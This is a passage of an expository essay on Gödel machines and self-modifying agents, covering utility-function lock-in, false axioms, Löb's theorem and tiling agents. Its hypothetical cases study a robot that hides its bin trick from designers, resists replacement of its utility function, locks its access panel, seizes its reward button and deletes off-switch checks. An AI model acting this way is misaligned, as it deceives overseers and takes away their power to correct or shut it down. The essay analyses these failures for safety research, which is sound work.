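Telling the robot about the mistake would not help. Suppose the designers send it a memo explaining that they meant clean floors. The robot can record the memo as a theorem and, with suitable axioms about people, prove that its designers wanted clean floors. It still cannot prove that keeping the floors clean would collect more dust. Soares and colleagues discuss the general case of an agent that maximizes a function U and learns that its programmers intended another function, U*. By default, the agent has an incentive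 to prevent them from replacing U with U*, since the change rates poorly according to U, and it may also have an incentive to deceive them. The robot could use the memo mainly to predict that its designers will object if they see it emptying its bin, and then empty the bin at night to avoid being seen.

The initial standard of judgement persists even if no particular piece of code does, because each version of the software was the one that did best by the standard of the version before it. The robot might replace the routine that counts dust with a faster one, then merge the calculation into its planning software, and later delete it after proving that one fixed sequence of movements collects the most dust. A designer looking for the original mistake might then find no line to correct.

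### Paying for a change of function

The robot can still replace its utility function if the switch scores higher under the current one. The new function has to offer something that new behaviour alone couldn't, because a robot that only needs to move differently can rewrite its problem solver and keep its utility function. A new function might take less time to compute, or it might lead people to treat the robot differently.

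The designers could use this by offering the robot extra dust if it installs the intended function. They would tip the dust into its bin, where its sensor would count it as collected. Under the robot's current utility function, installing the intended function is worth 90 grams and carrying on is worth 480, so any offer above 390 grams is enough. With an offer of 400 grams, installing the intended function is worth 490, and the target theorem becomes true.

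The offer has to expire. If it always stayed open, the robot could use the trick for as long as possible and install the intended function an hour before the end of its life. It would collect about 876 grams that way, so accepting the offer now would no longer be better than carrying on. The robot also needs a proof that the designers are likely enough to hand over the dust. It can foresee that after the change it will care about clean floors and have no reason to insist on its 400 grams. An automatic device that releases the dust when the function changes would be more convincing than a promise.

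A threat can have the same effect as a payment. Suppose the designers will inspect the robot after ten hours and switch it off for good unless they find the intended function. Just before the inspection, keeping the current function is worth nothing, and installing the intended one is worth 90 × 0.9 = 81 grams, so the change passes. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a text on the website of the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, describes a similar bargain in which criminal systems may agree to put "law-abiding terms" in their utilities to avoid incarceration.

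The designers still cannot be sure of getting what they asked for. Carrying on includes everything the searcher would find before the inspection, and it might find a function that looks right to the inspectors but still allows the trick when nobody is at home. If that is worth more than 81 grams, the honest change fails. Changes of this kind can also make a machine harder to influence. A machine that expects blackmail might gain by adopting a function under which giving in has extremely low utility, because people who know about the function would have less reason to threaten the machine.

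Offers and threats can sometimes get a Gödel machine to replace its initial utility function, but only if someone outside notices the mistake, controls something that the wrong function counts, and offers enough of it. After the change, the rule protects the new function. A robot whose new function rewards clean floors will refuse to go back to counting dust, for the same reason that it used to refuse the opposite change.

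### Rewards sent from outside

The dust robot's designers fixed what counts as success before it started work. Schmidhuber's typical utility function is less specific. It adds up rewards that arrive as inputs, so the people who send them can decide what to reward as they go along.

Suppose the robot's owner presses a button to send it 1 point for each hour in which the floor stays clean. When the owner notices the robot emptying its bin, he stops sending points. The trick now earns no points, and the robot can prove that it would do better to go back to cleaning. The owner has corrected the robot's behaviour within an hour without changing its utility function. This is an advantage over the function that counts dust, and it covers any mistake that the owner can recognize and respond to in time.

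But the function still counts points, whatever the owner means by them, so the machine has an incentive to influence how they arrive. Schmidhuber's design partly limits this by forbidding rewrites from overwriting memory that the hardware reserves, including the inputs. The machine therefore cannot simply write rewards into its own input. However, it can still act on the outside world, which includes the button that delivers the rewards.

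Suppose the robot needs ten hours to seize the button and earns nothing during that time. If it succeeds, it can send itself 5 points an hour for the remaining 90 hours, or 450 in all. If it fails, the owner switches it off. Honest cleaning would earn 100 points over the same 100 hours. With a 20% chance of success, the attempt has an expected value of 90 points, so the robot keeps cleaning. With a 30% chance, the expected value is 135, and a rewrite that prepared the robot for the attempt could satisfy the target theorem. The robot's chances are likely to rise as it improves, so the owner's control may be weakest when the robot is most capable.

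A proof that the machine will leave its utility function alone does not rule out tampering with its rewards. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove that if agents judge the future by their current utility function and foresee the effects of changing themselves, they make only changes that are harmless by that function's standard. One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a computer program and is rewarded for winning. They note in a footnote that the result does not stop the agent from altering the program to report high rewards without any wins.

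Designers can also dilute the owner's influence by letting the machine reward itself. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, splits a learning agent's reward into an external part and an internal part, and suggests that the two might simply be added. The external part comes from the environment, for example when the agent bumps into a wall or reaches a goal set by a teacher. The internal part rewards the agent's curiosity whenever it learns to compress its record of past observations better.

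If the cleaning robot earned 2 points an hour for exploring cupboards and its owner offered 1 point an hour for cleaning, it would explore. To get it to clean, the owner would have to offer more than 2 points an hour, or penalize exploring by more than 1 point an hour, until the robot had nothing new to learn from the cupboards. Outside rewards still influence such a machine, but they have to exceed rewards from a source the owner does not control.

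### Safeguards that the function does not score

A Gödel machine can rewrite its initial software, including any safeguards that designers put there to make up for a doubtful utility function.

Suppose the dust robot's software regularly checks an off switch, using 0.1% of its running time. If nobody will ever press the switch, removing the check would let a robot that collects 500 grams collect about half a gram more. The strict target theorem requires only some gain, however small. If somebody might press the switch, the robot has a much stronger reason to remove the check, since it collects no dust while it is off. Under the relaxed target theorem, which accepts changes that leave utility the same, the robot could remove even a safeguard that doesn't reduce utility.

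A safeguard may also disappear as a side effect, even if the machine never identifies it as an obstacle. A new program that plans twice as fast might lack an off-switch routine, and the proof that the program is better would not have to mention the routine.

Adding a term for the safeguard to the utility function does not necessarily solve the problem. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Its utility function rewards a proper shutdown when someone presses the shutdown button, and is adjusted so that the agent is indifferent to whether anyone presses it. They prove that the agent would not accept even the slightest loss on its ordinary task to make the machinery obey a shutdown command, however low a utility the shutdown part of the function assigns to machinery that keeps running. The difficulty comes from how the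 function balances its two parts, which is relevant to any attempt to write a function that allows correction.

The capacity to learn from people can be a safeguard of this kind. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a self-modifying agent can raise its expected performance while eroding the conditions it needs to learn later. Training with human feedback works only if the agent can generalize from a limited number of corrections. If the agent alters its learning procedure, or the range of hypotheses it can represent, the same corrections may eventually have little effect. A Gödel machine keeps its capacity to learn if that capacity contributes to utility, but the capacity to learn that its utility function was a mistake has no value under that function.

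In some designs the machine is likely to remove a safeguard, but this isn't certain. The proof searcher may never find a proof that removing it helps, or may spend its time on larger gains. The machine may also predict that people will check for the safeguard and shut the machine down if it is missing. In that case, keeping the safeguard gives higher expected utility, at least for as long as people keep checking.

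### When the machine deletes its proof searcher

A rewrite can also remove the proof searcher, the part of the machine that could in principle approve a repair. In *2006*, a survey written for AI's fiftieth anniversary, Schmidhuber (2007) says that designers can build the machine so that its utility function guarantees the global optimality of every rewrite, "even those rewrites that destroy the proof searcher".

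He expects such deletions mainly in "uninteresting" environments, where repeating one simple action yields the most utility. But whether an environment is interesting depends partly on the utility function. A house with people, pets and furniture gives a cleaning robot plenty to learn, but a robot that counts dust and has found the bin trick may do best there by repeating one cycle of movements. If the robot can prove this, further searching only wastes power, and it may replace all its software with a short program that empties the bin, collects the dust and starts again.

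That program may have no utility function at all. In that case, the designers could no longer persuade the robot to accept a change by offering it dust, because no part of it would work out what the offer was worth. Nothing inside the robot would lead it to correct the mistake.

The robot may now be easier for someone standing next to it to correct. A short program that repeats a cycle does not predict that its owner is about to switch it off, so it does nothing to prevent this. The exception is a machine that set up defences before deleting its proof searcher. A machine that expects interference and can foresee that it will stop reasoning has a motive to set up such defences, because its proof has to cover everything that happens after the rewrite.

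### Correction from outside

The proof requirement applies only to rewrites that the machine makes. The designers can stop the computer, find the −1 in its memory and replace it with −5, as people ordinarily correct software, without proving that the change is an improvement under the old function. Even if a Gödel machine cannot repair its own utility function, its designers may be able to do so easily, particularly before its first rewrite, when they know where everything is.

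The repair may become harder later, because preventing it can raise utility. Just after the dust robot adopts the trick, for example, it would collect 500 grams in its remaining 100 hours if left unchanged. If the designers install the intended function ten hours from then, the robot will collect 50 grams before the change and 81 after it, for a total of 131. Under the function it has when it adopts the trick, the change would be a loss of 369 grams.

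Now suppose the robot could lock its access panel by giving up 5 grams. If the chance of an edit is 1%, the lock saves only 3.69 grams on average, less than the robot gives up. If the chance is 10%, the lock saves 36.9 grams, and a rewrite that makes the robot install it can satisfy the target theorem. The designers' intentions affect this calculation only through the risk of an edit, and the break-even risk is about 1.4%.

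To make such a rewrite, the robot has to prove that the lock is worthwhile. If its axioms do not cover people editing its memory, it may be unable to prove anything about the benefit of preventing them. Its designers could then step in, but only because the machine's description of its situation was incomplete. However, the robot needs a proof only for rewrites, not for ordinary actions. The initial problem solver might be a learning program that has already found that robots with locked panels collect more dust, and it could turn the key without proving anything.

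Everitt and colleagues use the Gödel machine as an example in their account of self-modification, but their model leaves out the possibility that someone else, such as the creator, changes the agent's function back. In discussing the limits of their result, they note that if the initial function is wrong, the agent will resist its designers' attempts to change it. Whether a Gödel machine would resist depends on what it can do and what it can prove. Steunebrink's idea of raising a system by testing and correcting it could work well while the system has little control over its surroundings. The designers would have to find the important mistakes before the system could prove that keeping the designers out was worthwhile.

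### What the proof requirement adds

An obvious objection is that the dust robot refuses the intended function because it maximizes expected utility, not because it relies on proofs, and that any other maximizer would do the same. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions, though some exceptional systems would want to modify theirs. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) similarly holds that agents with most values would act to prevent any further update to those values. Armstrong considers this worse in an agent that learns its values on the job, since its current values influence its work and give it many chances to affect what it learns.

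This is correct as far as the robot's preferences go. If the robot estimated the value of each option instead of using proofs, the intended function would still come out at about 90 grams against 480. The lock-in comes from judging a new standard by the present one rather than from formal logic, so a machine that relied on tests would have the same problem.

Requiring proof does matter for accidental changes to the utility function. A robot that relies on rough estimates might wrongly value the intended function at 510 grams and install it, repairing itself by luck. It would be more likely to install a useless function, since these far outnumber good ones. Over thousands of rewrites, it could drift unpredictably far from its initial function. A Gödel machine with sound axioms does not drift, which is a great advantage if its initial function is right but prevents even an accidental repair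 if the function is wrong.

The proof requirement can also delay resistance to changes in the utility function. A robot that acts on estimates could rewrite itself to block an edit as soon as it suspected one was coming. A Gödel machine has to wait for a proof, and may never find one. So the requirement that helps protect the initial utility function from the machine's own errors may also give people more time to change it from outside. How much more is hard to say, because it depends on the proof searcher and on what the initial problem solver does without proof.

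Proofs give no evidence that the utility function was right to begin with. A thousand valid proofs about dust give no more reason than one to believe that the designers wanted dust. People who trusted the robot because every rewrite carried a proof would be relying on the part of the process that was never in doubt. The robot would approve a repair to its utility function only if the current function made accepting the repair worthwhile, as some functions written to allow correction try to do.

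## When the axioms are false, missing or contradictory

The dust robot described its surroundings correctly but valued the wrong outcome. Now suppose a machine has the utility function its designers intended, but one of its axioms is mistaken. Unlike the dust robot, this machine would gain from a repair, because correcting the axiom would bring more of what it already values. But it must first prove that the repair is worthwhile, using an axiom system that still contains the mistake.

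If axioms are missing, the machine overlooks improvements. If an axiom is false, it can reject good rewrites and accept bad ones for as long as it runs. If the axioms contradict each other, it can prove that any rewrite is an improvement.

### Missing axioms

Suppose the delivery robot receives the records of another robot, which uses a different route planner. Over 200 trips in the same town, the other planner was ten minutes faster on average. The first robot can add all 200 times to a proof with state2theorem, the instruction that turns memory contents into theorems. But to prove that the other planner will also be faster tomorrow, it needs an axiom that connects past trips with future ones, for example that the delays on all trips come from the same probability distribution. Without such an axiom, it keeps its slower planner no matter how many records it receives.

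A gap like this makes the machine too cautious, but whatever it proves from true axioms is still true. Schmidhuber compares the machine's limits with Rice's theorem and Blum's speed-up theorem. If a property concerns what programs compute and only some programs have it, then by Rice's theorem no program can decide for every program whether that program has the property. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* applies this to successors, concluding that no program can correctly decide, for every possible successor, whether it reaches a given level of performance. Blum's theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves one of them, a much faster program exists.

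Designers can fill particular gaps in the axioms, but not all of them. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that a gate relying on one fixed, sound proof system misses infinitely many real improvements. Some gaps concern the machine's trust in its successors. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that, in one logic-based model, naive designs either put off an important task forever or cannot justify safe rewrites.

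Schmidhuber replies that humans cannot do much without a proof either. This reply has some merit, since the machine can reason about probabilities and act on uncertain evidence. When people ask whether proofs make sense in an uncertain world, Schmidhuber points out that machine learning researchers have published many proofs about methods for handling uncertainty. If people can write down the assumptions behind their reasoning, designers can add them to the machine.

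But people often act on assumptions they have never written down. Most delivery managers would try the faster planner after seeing the records, and go back to the old one if it did badly in their own town. They might then work out what was different about the other robot's trips and change their assumptions. Their judgement can be wrong, which is why Schmidhuber wants proofs, but they can still act without one.

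Schmidhuber leaves open whether humans are probabilistic Gödel machines. He thinks "they better be", but says that the formal system humans start with seems to differ substantially from traditional logic and probability. If so, a limit on what follows from one machine's axioms need not apply to people. *The Self-Improvement Problem* also restricts its theorems to automatic procedures that always reach a decision, which excludes a gate that consults a human. The theorems therefore leave open whether people judge improvements better.

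### False axioms that never produce a contradiction

A false axiom can do more lasting damage. Suppose a machine watches someone toss a bent coin once a round. Before each toss, it can buy a ticket that costs 0.7 units and pays 1 unit if the coin lands heads. According to the machine's axioms, the chance of heads is either 0.5 or 0.6, with equal probability, but the true chance is 0.9.

Buying a ticket actually gains 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 units a round on average, but the machine's axioms imply an average loss of at least 0.1. The machine therefore declines every time and forgoes about 200 units over 1,000 rounds.

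Watching the coin does not help. After 100 tosses with 90 heads, the machine calculates that this result is about 1.4 million times as likely if the chance of heads is 0.6 as if it is 0.5. It becomes almost certain that the chance is 0.6, so the ticket still appears to lose 0.1. But if the chance were 0.6, only about one in 40 billion runs of 100 tosses would produce 90 or more heads. A statistician would reject both possibilities and look for a third. The machine's axioms do not contain a third, and no sequence of heads and tails, however unlikely, can contradict them.

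Suppose the proof searcher considers a rewrite that would allow 0.9 as a possible chance of heads. With 90 heads on record, the rewritten machine would start buying tickets, and by the present axioms it would lose about 0.1 on each. If nobody sold tickets any more, the rewrite would make no difference and would only take time to install. Either way, the rewrite has no value by the present axioms, so the machine cannot justify it. The machine also has no reason to study the coin more closely, because learning whether the chance is 0.5 or 0.6 could not change its decision.

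The same axioms can lead the machine to adopt a harmful rewrite. Suppose someone offers tickets that cost 0.3 and pay 1 if the coin lands tails. The machine puts the chance of tails at 0.4 or more, so it expects to gain at least 0.1 a round, but it will lose 0.2 on average. It can therefore prove that rewriting itself to buy these tickets automatically is an improvement. After 1,000 rounds it will have lost about 200 units where it expected to gain 100 or more, and under its axioms this is just very bad luck. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm, which compares reward before and after a change, would undo this rewrite.

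False axioms can also make the machine abandon good behaviour. The initial problem solver doesn't need proofs, so it might be a learning program that buys heads tickets because they have paid off so far, earning 0.2 a round. But the searcher can prove from the false axioms that stopping these purchases would save the machine 0.1 a round, and the resulting rewrite ends purchases that were profitable. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber called adding a proof searcher to an existing problem solver "always harmless", though they warned about badly chosen utility functions. The warning should also cover badly chosen axioms.

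An axiom can be slightly wrong without doing this kind of damage. Suppose the designers had also allowed for a 0.8 chance of heads, but given it a probability of only 1%. After 30 tosses with 27 heads, the machine would value a heads ticket at about 0.77 and start buying. Its axioms would still be false, since the true chance is 0.9, but they would lead to the right decision. The lasting damage comes from giving zero probability to the truth and to everything close enough to it.

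Some of the environment axioms that Schmidhuber suggests carry this risk. One is that the machine's current input always identifies the state of its environment. Suppose a robot works in a building where two corridors look identical, but only one has a charger at the end. If it visits both equally often, it finds a charger half the time. A rewrite that recorded which stairs the robot had climbed would let it locate the charger. But the axiom implies that the stairs add no information once the robot has seen the corridor, so remembering them would waste memory.

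Schmidhuber's petrol-hunting robot starts from a less restrictive assumption, called the Speed Prior. It treats environments that are hard to compute as unlikely but doesn't exclude them all, so evidence can gradually outweigh a bad starting guess. Even a very wide set of possibilities leaves something out, such as environments that no computer could calculate. Asked about these, Schmidhuber replies that physicists already use finite strings of symbols to prove theorems about uncountably many objects. A machine could therefore reason about such environments if its designers gave it axioms that allow for them.

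### Consistency and soundness in the optimality theorem

According to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, any rewrite that the machine adopts has higher utility than waiting for another. If utility means the machine's actual average payoff, the coin machine's purchase of tails tickets is a counterexample, because the theorem requires only consistent axioms and the coin machine has them.

If the axioms are consistent, that guarantees only that a machine that has proved switching is better cannot also prove the opposite. To conclude that switching really is better, we also need the axioms to be sound, though they could be false about matters that never affect a target theorem.

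The problem arises in arithmetic as well as with probabilities. Mathematicians generally assume that the usual axioms for whole numbers are consistent. If they are, the axiom "there is a proof of 0 = 1 from the usual axioms" is false, but adding it creates no contradiction. A contradiction would mean that the usual axioms refute the new one and so prove their own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The enlarged system is therefore consistent but unsound.

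Suppose a machine that can run forever uses this system as its axioms. Another computer is working through every possible proof from the usual axioms. For one day, the machine can sign a contract under which it gives up 10 units now and receives 1,000 when the computer finds a proof of 0 = 1. The machine can prove from its own axioms that the computer will eventually find one, so signing seems to be worth 990 units. It rewrites itself to sign and loses 10 units, because the computer never finds such a proof.

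The machine also never observes anything that conflicts with its axioms. For any particular date, it can prove, correctly, that no proof of 0 = 1 will turn up by then. It can also prove that one will turn up at some later date, so another year without payment matches what it can prove.

Later work repeats Schmidhuber's condition that the axioms be consistent. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* restates the optimality theorem for its own framework and holds that consistency "turns the proof into a true utility comparison", but that step requires soundness. *The Self-Improvement Problem* calls the Gödel machine "sound by construction", which is correct only if its axioms are sound. Replacing "consistent" with "sound" fixes the theorem, but soundness is a much harder condition for designers to meet because they cannot check it by studying the axioms alone.

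### Contradictory axioms

Suppose the delivery robot's designers described a completely predictable environment, which Schmidhuber's design permits. Their axioms imply that the depot door is open at step 5,000, and therefore that a certain input bit is 1 at that step. But somebody has closed the door, so the bit is 0. When a proof technique calls state2theorem, the robot records this value as a theorem, which contradicts the theorem that the bit is 1.

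If the axioms contradict each other, every statement has a proof, including the target theorem for any rewrite. Each step of such a proof follows the rules of inference, so check() accepts the proof and starts the rewrite.

Which rewrite the machine makes depends on the order of the search rather than on merit. The set-switchprog instruction accepts any non-empty stretch of scratch memory as a candidate. If the searcher favours short proof techniques, as Schmidhuber proposes, it will tend to try short candidates first. Most short bit strings are not useful programs, so the robot might overwrite its software with nonsense.

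A contradiction therefore has the opposite effect to the coin machine's false axiom, since it lets the machine justify any change. A rewrite that corrected the axioms, or a faulty utility function, would pass as easily as any other. But such repairs are a tiny share of all possible rewrites, and after the first bad rewrite there may be no working searcher left to find them. If the searcher never derives the contradiction, the machine may carry on as though its axioms were consistent.

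Schmidhuber takes precautions to stop state2theorem from creating contradictions through bad readings. For example, the number that marks the current instruction changes many times while a program reads it. He suggests that the hardware could copy such values to a reserved part of memory at regular intervals. The machine can also sometimes analyse its own code to work out a value it can't read. He compares the remaining limits to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which measuring a thing can disturb it. These precautions do not help with the depot door, because the robot read the bit correctly and the mistake is in the axiom.

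Schmidhuber observes that probabilistic axioms avoid "certain issues of axiomatic consistency", because a prediction with a probability below 1 does not necessarily cause a contradiction when it fails. If the robot's axioms gave the door a 99.9% chance of being open, finding it closed would be surprising but would not contradict them. Probabilistic axioms can still contradict each other, however. Two axioms that gave the same event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 would conflict whether or not the event happened.

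Probabilistic axioms can also turn a contradiction into a lasting error. Suppose the depot closes for good, but the axioms fix the chance that it is open at 99.9% each day, whatever happened on earlier days. The robot will drive to the closed door every morning and still expect it to be open the next day, much as the coin machine kept expecting fewer heads. The designers could avoid both problems by treating the chance as unknown and giving some probability to low values. The robot would then change its route after a few closed mornings.

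### Wrong descriptions of the hardware

A Gödel machine also needs axioms about the computer it runs on. Suppose its designers state that reading from memory takes one step, when it takes five. One of the proof searcher's subroutines performs three additions, which take one step each, and a candidate rewrite replaces them with a single read from a table. The machine proves that the rewrite is three times as fast, but the new subroutine actually takes five steps instead of three and delays every later proof that the searcher uses it to find.

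The machine has a clock, so it could discover this by timing a read. But if its axioms imply that the clock will advance by one and state2theorem records an advance of five, the axioms and the record contradict each other, and any rewrite can pass. The same mistake by the designers can therefore slow the machine slightly or lead to the loss of all its software, depending on whether a proof technique happens to read the clock.

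Even an accurate description of the design leaves out hardware faults. Schmidhuber thinks a probabilistic Gödel machine may be the most realistic kind, since any real hardware makes errors. Its theorems are true only with some probability. Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fault. The whole proof then has about a 90% chance of being free of faults. If the rewrite gains 100 units when the proof is right and loses 1,000 when there was a fault, it loses about 5 units on average, and the machine should reject it.

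The machine takes the fault rate for this calculation from its axioms. If the designers wrote 1 in a million, the proof would appear 99% reliable and the rewrite would seem to gain about 89 units, so the machine would accept it.

### Can the machine revise its axioms?

The changes Schmidhuber has in mind save time by adding theorems derived from the axioms as new axioms, or by replacing the old axioms with them. The coin machine could adopt "heads tickets at 0.7 lose money" as an axiom and stop repeating the calculation. Adding such a theorem shortens proofs but makes no new statement provable, so it does not correct the mistake. If the theorem replaces the original axiom, the mistake also becomes harder to find, because "0.5 or 0.6" no longer appears among the axioms.

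In principle, a machine could remove an error by replacing an axiom with a weaker theorem. For example, the axiom that the chance of heads is 0.5 or 0.6 implies that the chance lies between 0 and 1. A machine that assumed only the weaker claim would no longer rule out the truth, but it might start buying heads tickets, which is a loss under the present axioms. It would make the replacement only if it could prove that the shorter axiom would save memory and that the loss was small enough, perhaps because nobody will sell tickets again.

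Schmidhuber gives derived theorems only as an example of what the machine might install. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* points out that the text of the axioms is in memory the machine can rewrite, so only the machine's own evaluation protects it. The machine can add an axiom that does not follow from the old ones if it proves that doing so raises expected utility.

Telling the machine the truth may not be enough to correct a false axiom. Suppose its axioms wrongly exclude a 0.9 chance of heads, and also state that 99% of its designers' messages are true. If the designers then tell it that the chance is 0.9, the machine can prove that this message is one of the few false ones. If the axioms had left the chance open, the message could have supplied the missing value.

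The designers could offer a guarantee instead. Suppose 100 rounds remain, and they promise to refund any overall loss on tickets and to pay 1 unit if the machine accepts 0.9 as a possibility. By its present axioms, buying tickets can then cost it nothing, and it gains at least 1 unit. If the machine can prove that the designers will keep their promise, the rewrite passes. In reality the tickets should earn it about 20 units, so the designers will almost certainly have nothing to refund.

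The designers can also edit the axiom directly. Under its present axioms, the machine would expect the edit to lose it about 10 units on the 100 tickets, so it has a reason to prevent the edit if doing so would lose it less than that. But the edit would leave its utility function unchanged, and the machine would be better off by that function. A refund would be a poor way to change the dust robot's utility function, because the robot correctly predicted that keeping the floors clean would bring in less dust, and its designers would have to make up the difference.

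## Tiling agents: can a prover trust its successor?

Even if a Gödel machine has the utility function its designers intended and all its axioms are true, it may be unable to justify replacing itself with a better Gödel machine, which is one of the most useful rewrites it could make. The outcome depends on what the new machine will prove, so the old machine has to show beforehand that acting on those proofs will turn out well. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, makes this difficult when both machines use the same axioms.

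### Approving an agent without predicting it

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study the problem in a simpler setting than Schmidhuber's. Their agent has a goal, such as getting a parcel delivered, and takes an action only if it has proved that doing so serves the goal. One possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule. They call an agent "tiling" if it would approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

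If the successor could do only three things, the first agent could prove that each would get the parcel delivered. But a more capable successor is useful because it will find actions the first agent has not thought of. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, compares this with the position of the programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov. They did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched for moves, so they could conclude that it would try to win. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, use the same name for an agent's reasoning about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent.

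An agent that relies on proofs has an obvious argument for building its successor. The successor will act only on what it proves, and what it proves is true, so its actions will get the parcel delivered. But the agent has trouble proving the middle step, that what the successor proves is true.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be an axiom system that includes basic arithmetic, and let □φ stand for "T proves φ". The claim that T can be relied on about φ is then □φ → φ, or "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem is:

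If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

So T can prove that it is reliable about a statement only if it can already prove the statement itself.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system can prove that T does not prove φ. If T does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" to T creates no contradiction, so the enlarged system also proves its own consistency. The enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

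An agent can use a finished proof despite Löb's theorem. If another machine sends the delivery robot a proof in T, the robot can go through it line by line and so prove the conclusion for itself. But it can't prove beforehand that every proof the other machine might find will have a true conclusion.

### Where the argument for a successor breaks down

Let G be the statement that the parcel arrives. The robot may perform an action b only if T proves b → G, and its successor will follow the same rule with the same T. The robot tries to justify building the successor as follows:

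1. It reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will do b only if T proves b → G.
2. It wants to conclude that if the successor does b, the parcel arrives.
3. To get there, it needs □(b → G) → (b → G).
4. It doesn't know what the successor will do, so it needs this for every action the successor could perform.

One such action is throwing the parcel into the river. By Löb's theorem, if T proved the statement in step 3 for this action, T would also prove that the action gets the parcel delivered. A system that proved step 3 for every action would recommend all of them. A robot with sound axioms therefore cannot complete the argument, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

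The Löbian obstacle is stranger than the ordinary limits on what axioms can prove, because it applies even when the successor is an exact copy of the robot. The robot may act on its own proofs and still be unable to justify building a second robot that does the same.

The difficulty also arises for agents that do not rewrite themselves. Researchers in game theory, computer science and philosophy use logics of knowledge and belief to model agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of this kind become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves, and it proposes two replacements that avoid the obstacle.

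### A chain of weaker successors

The robot can approve a successor that uses a weaker axiom system. Suppose T₀ is a standard system. T₁ adds to T₀, for every statement φ, the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way. A robot using T₂ can then approve a successor that uses T₁. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because no system proves its own reliability.

| Generation | Axiom system | Successors it can approve by the general argument |
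|---|---|---|
| First | T₂ | Those that use T₁ or T₀ |
| Second | T₁ | Those that use T₀ |
| Third | T₀ | None |

The later robots also miss opportunities that the earlier ones would take. Suppose a computer is working through every possible proof from T₀, and someone offers each robot 10 units now in exchange for agreeing to pay 1,000 if the computer ever finds a proof of 0 = 1. The first two robots can prove that T₀ is consistent, so they can prove that they will never have to pay. The third robot cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent, so it refuses the offer.

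Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent that begins with T₇ can rewrite itself only seven times by this argument, and they find the solution unsatisfactory. The limit is less restrictive than it looks, because designers who expected hundreds of thousands of rewrites could start with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀. If a machine will run for a known number of steps, they can choose a starting number that it could never use up. Oddly, every improvement in the machine's abilities has to come with a loss in what its axioms can prove.

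### Fallenstein and Soares on the Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares (2014) use an agent with two parts. A suggester, which nobody needs to trust, proposes an action together with a proof that it is at least as good as a default action. A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise, it takes the default.

Suppose the default action is worth 50 units, and the suggester proposes installing a new version of the agent with the same two parts. The agent can prove that the new version would also get at least 50 units if it always performed its own default action, and that it will depart from this default only after proving that doing so is at least as good. To conclude that the new version is worth at least 50 units, the agent must also prove that whatever the new version proves is true. The agent can do this if the new version uses a weaker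 proof system, but not if it uses the same one.

A Gödel machine is very similar, except that by default it carries on as a Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it faces the same obstacle when it tries to rewrite itself into another Gödel machine with the same axioms. Even a small change to the proof searcher can raise the problem. Suppose the present searcher tries proof techniques in order of length, and the machine wants to try those about memory first. The altered searcher would use the same axioms and rules of inference, so it could prove only what the old one could eventually prove. But the benefit of the change comes from the rewrites that the altered searcher would approve. To count on them, the machine has to show that what the altered searcher proves is true, which amounts to showing that its own axioms are reliable.

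Fallenstein and Soares also find a difficulty in evaluating the option of not switching. The machine has to prove that switching is better than carrying on, and carrying on means continuing to act on its own proofs. It cannot prove that its axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the searcher could approve any program, which by luck might be the best one possible. The machine cannot rule this out, so it may be unable to prove that a good rewrite is better than waiting. Giving the successor weaker axioms doesn't help, because the machine still can't prove that its current axioms are consistent.

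### The procrastination paradox

An agent that assumes its successors' proofs are true can put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares show this with an agent that has to press a button at some point but does not care when. If the agent does nothing today, it will be in the same position tomorrow. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have a valid argument that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent does not need to press it today. It repeats this reasoning every day and never presses the button.

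An agent that uses ordinary set theory does press the button, because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from proving that leaving the job to its future self is safe. The obstacle therefore keeps the agent from putting the job off forever, and any way around the obstacle has to preserve this protection.

One of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own solutions is subject to the paradox. It uses an infinite sequence of axiom systems, each of which proves the next one sound, so the agent's successors never run out of systems. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* calls this sequence Marcello's Waterfall and explains that an agent using it puts off its goal forever because it believes its future self will achieve it.

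The sequence is consistent, but its systems prove falsehoods. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* presents a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that any such sequence extending ordinary arithmetic has only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model contains extra "numbers" larger than 1, 2, 3 and every other ordinary number. The agent can prove that somebody will press the button on day n for some n, but this n may be one of the extra numbers, in which case day n never arrives. The machine that signed a contract to be paid when a proof of 0 = 1 was found had the same problem.

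The paradox depends on a goal with no deadline and no penalty for delay. If pressing the button is worth 100 units today and 99 tomorrow, the agent presses it today. A Gödel machine with a finite life and a well-chosen utility function would usually have a reason not to wait forever. But switching from proofs to probabilities doesn't by itself remove the problem. Fallenstein and Soares note that the paradox arises in almost the same form in one probabilistic logic, which Paul Christiano and colleagues designed partly to avoid the Löbian obstacle.

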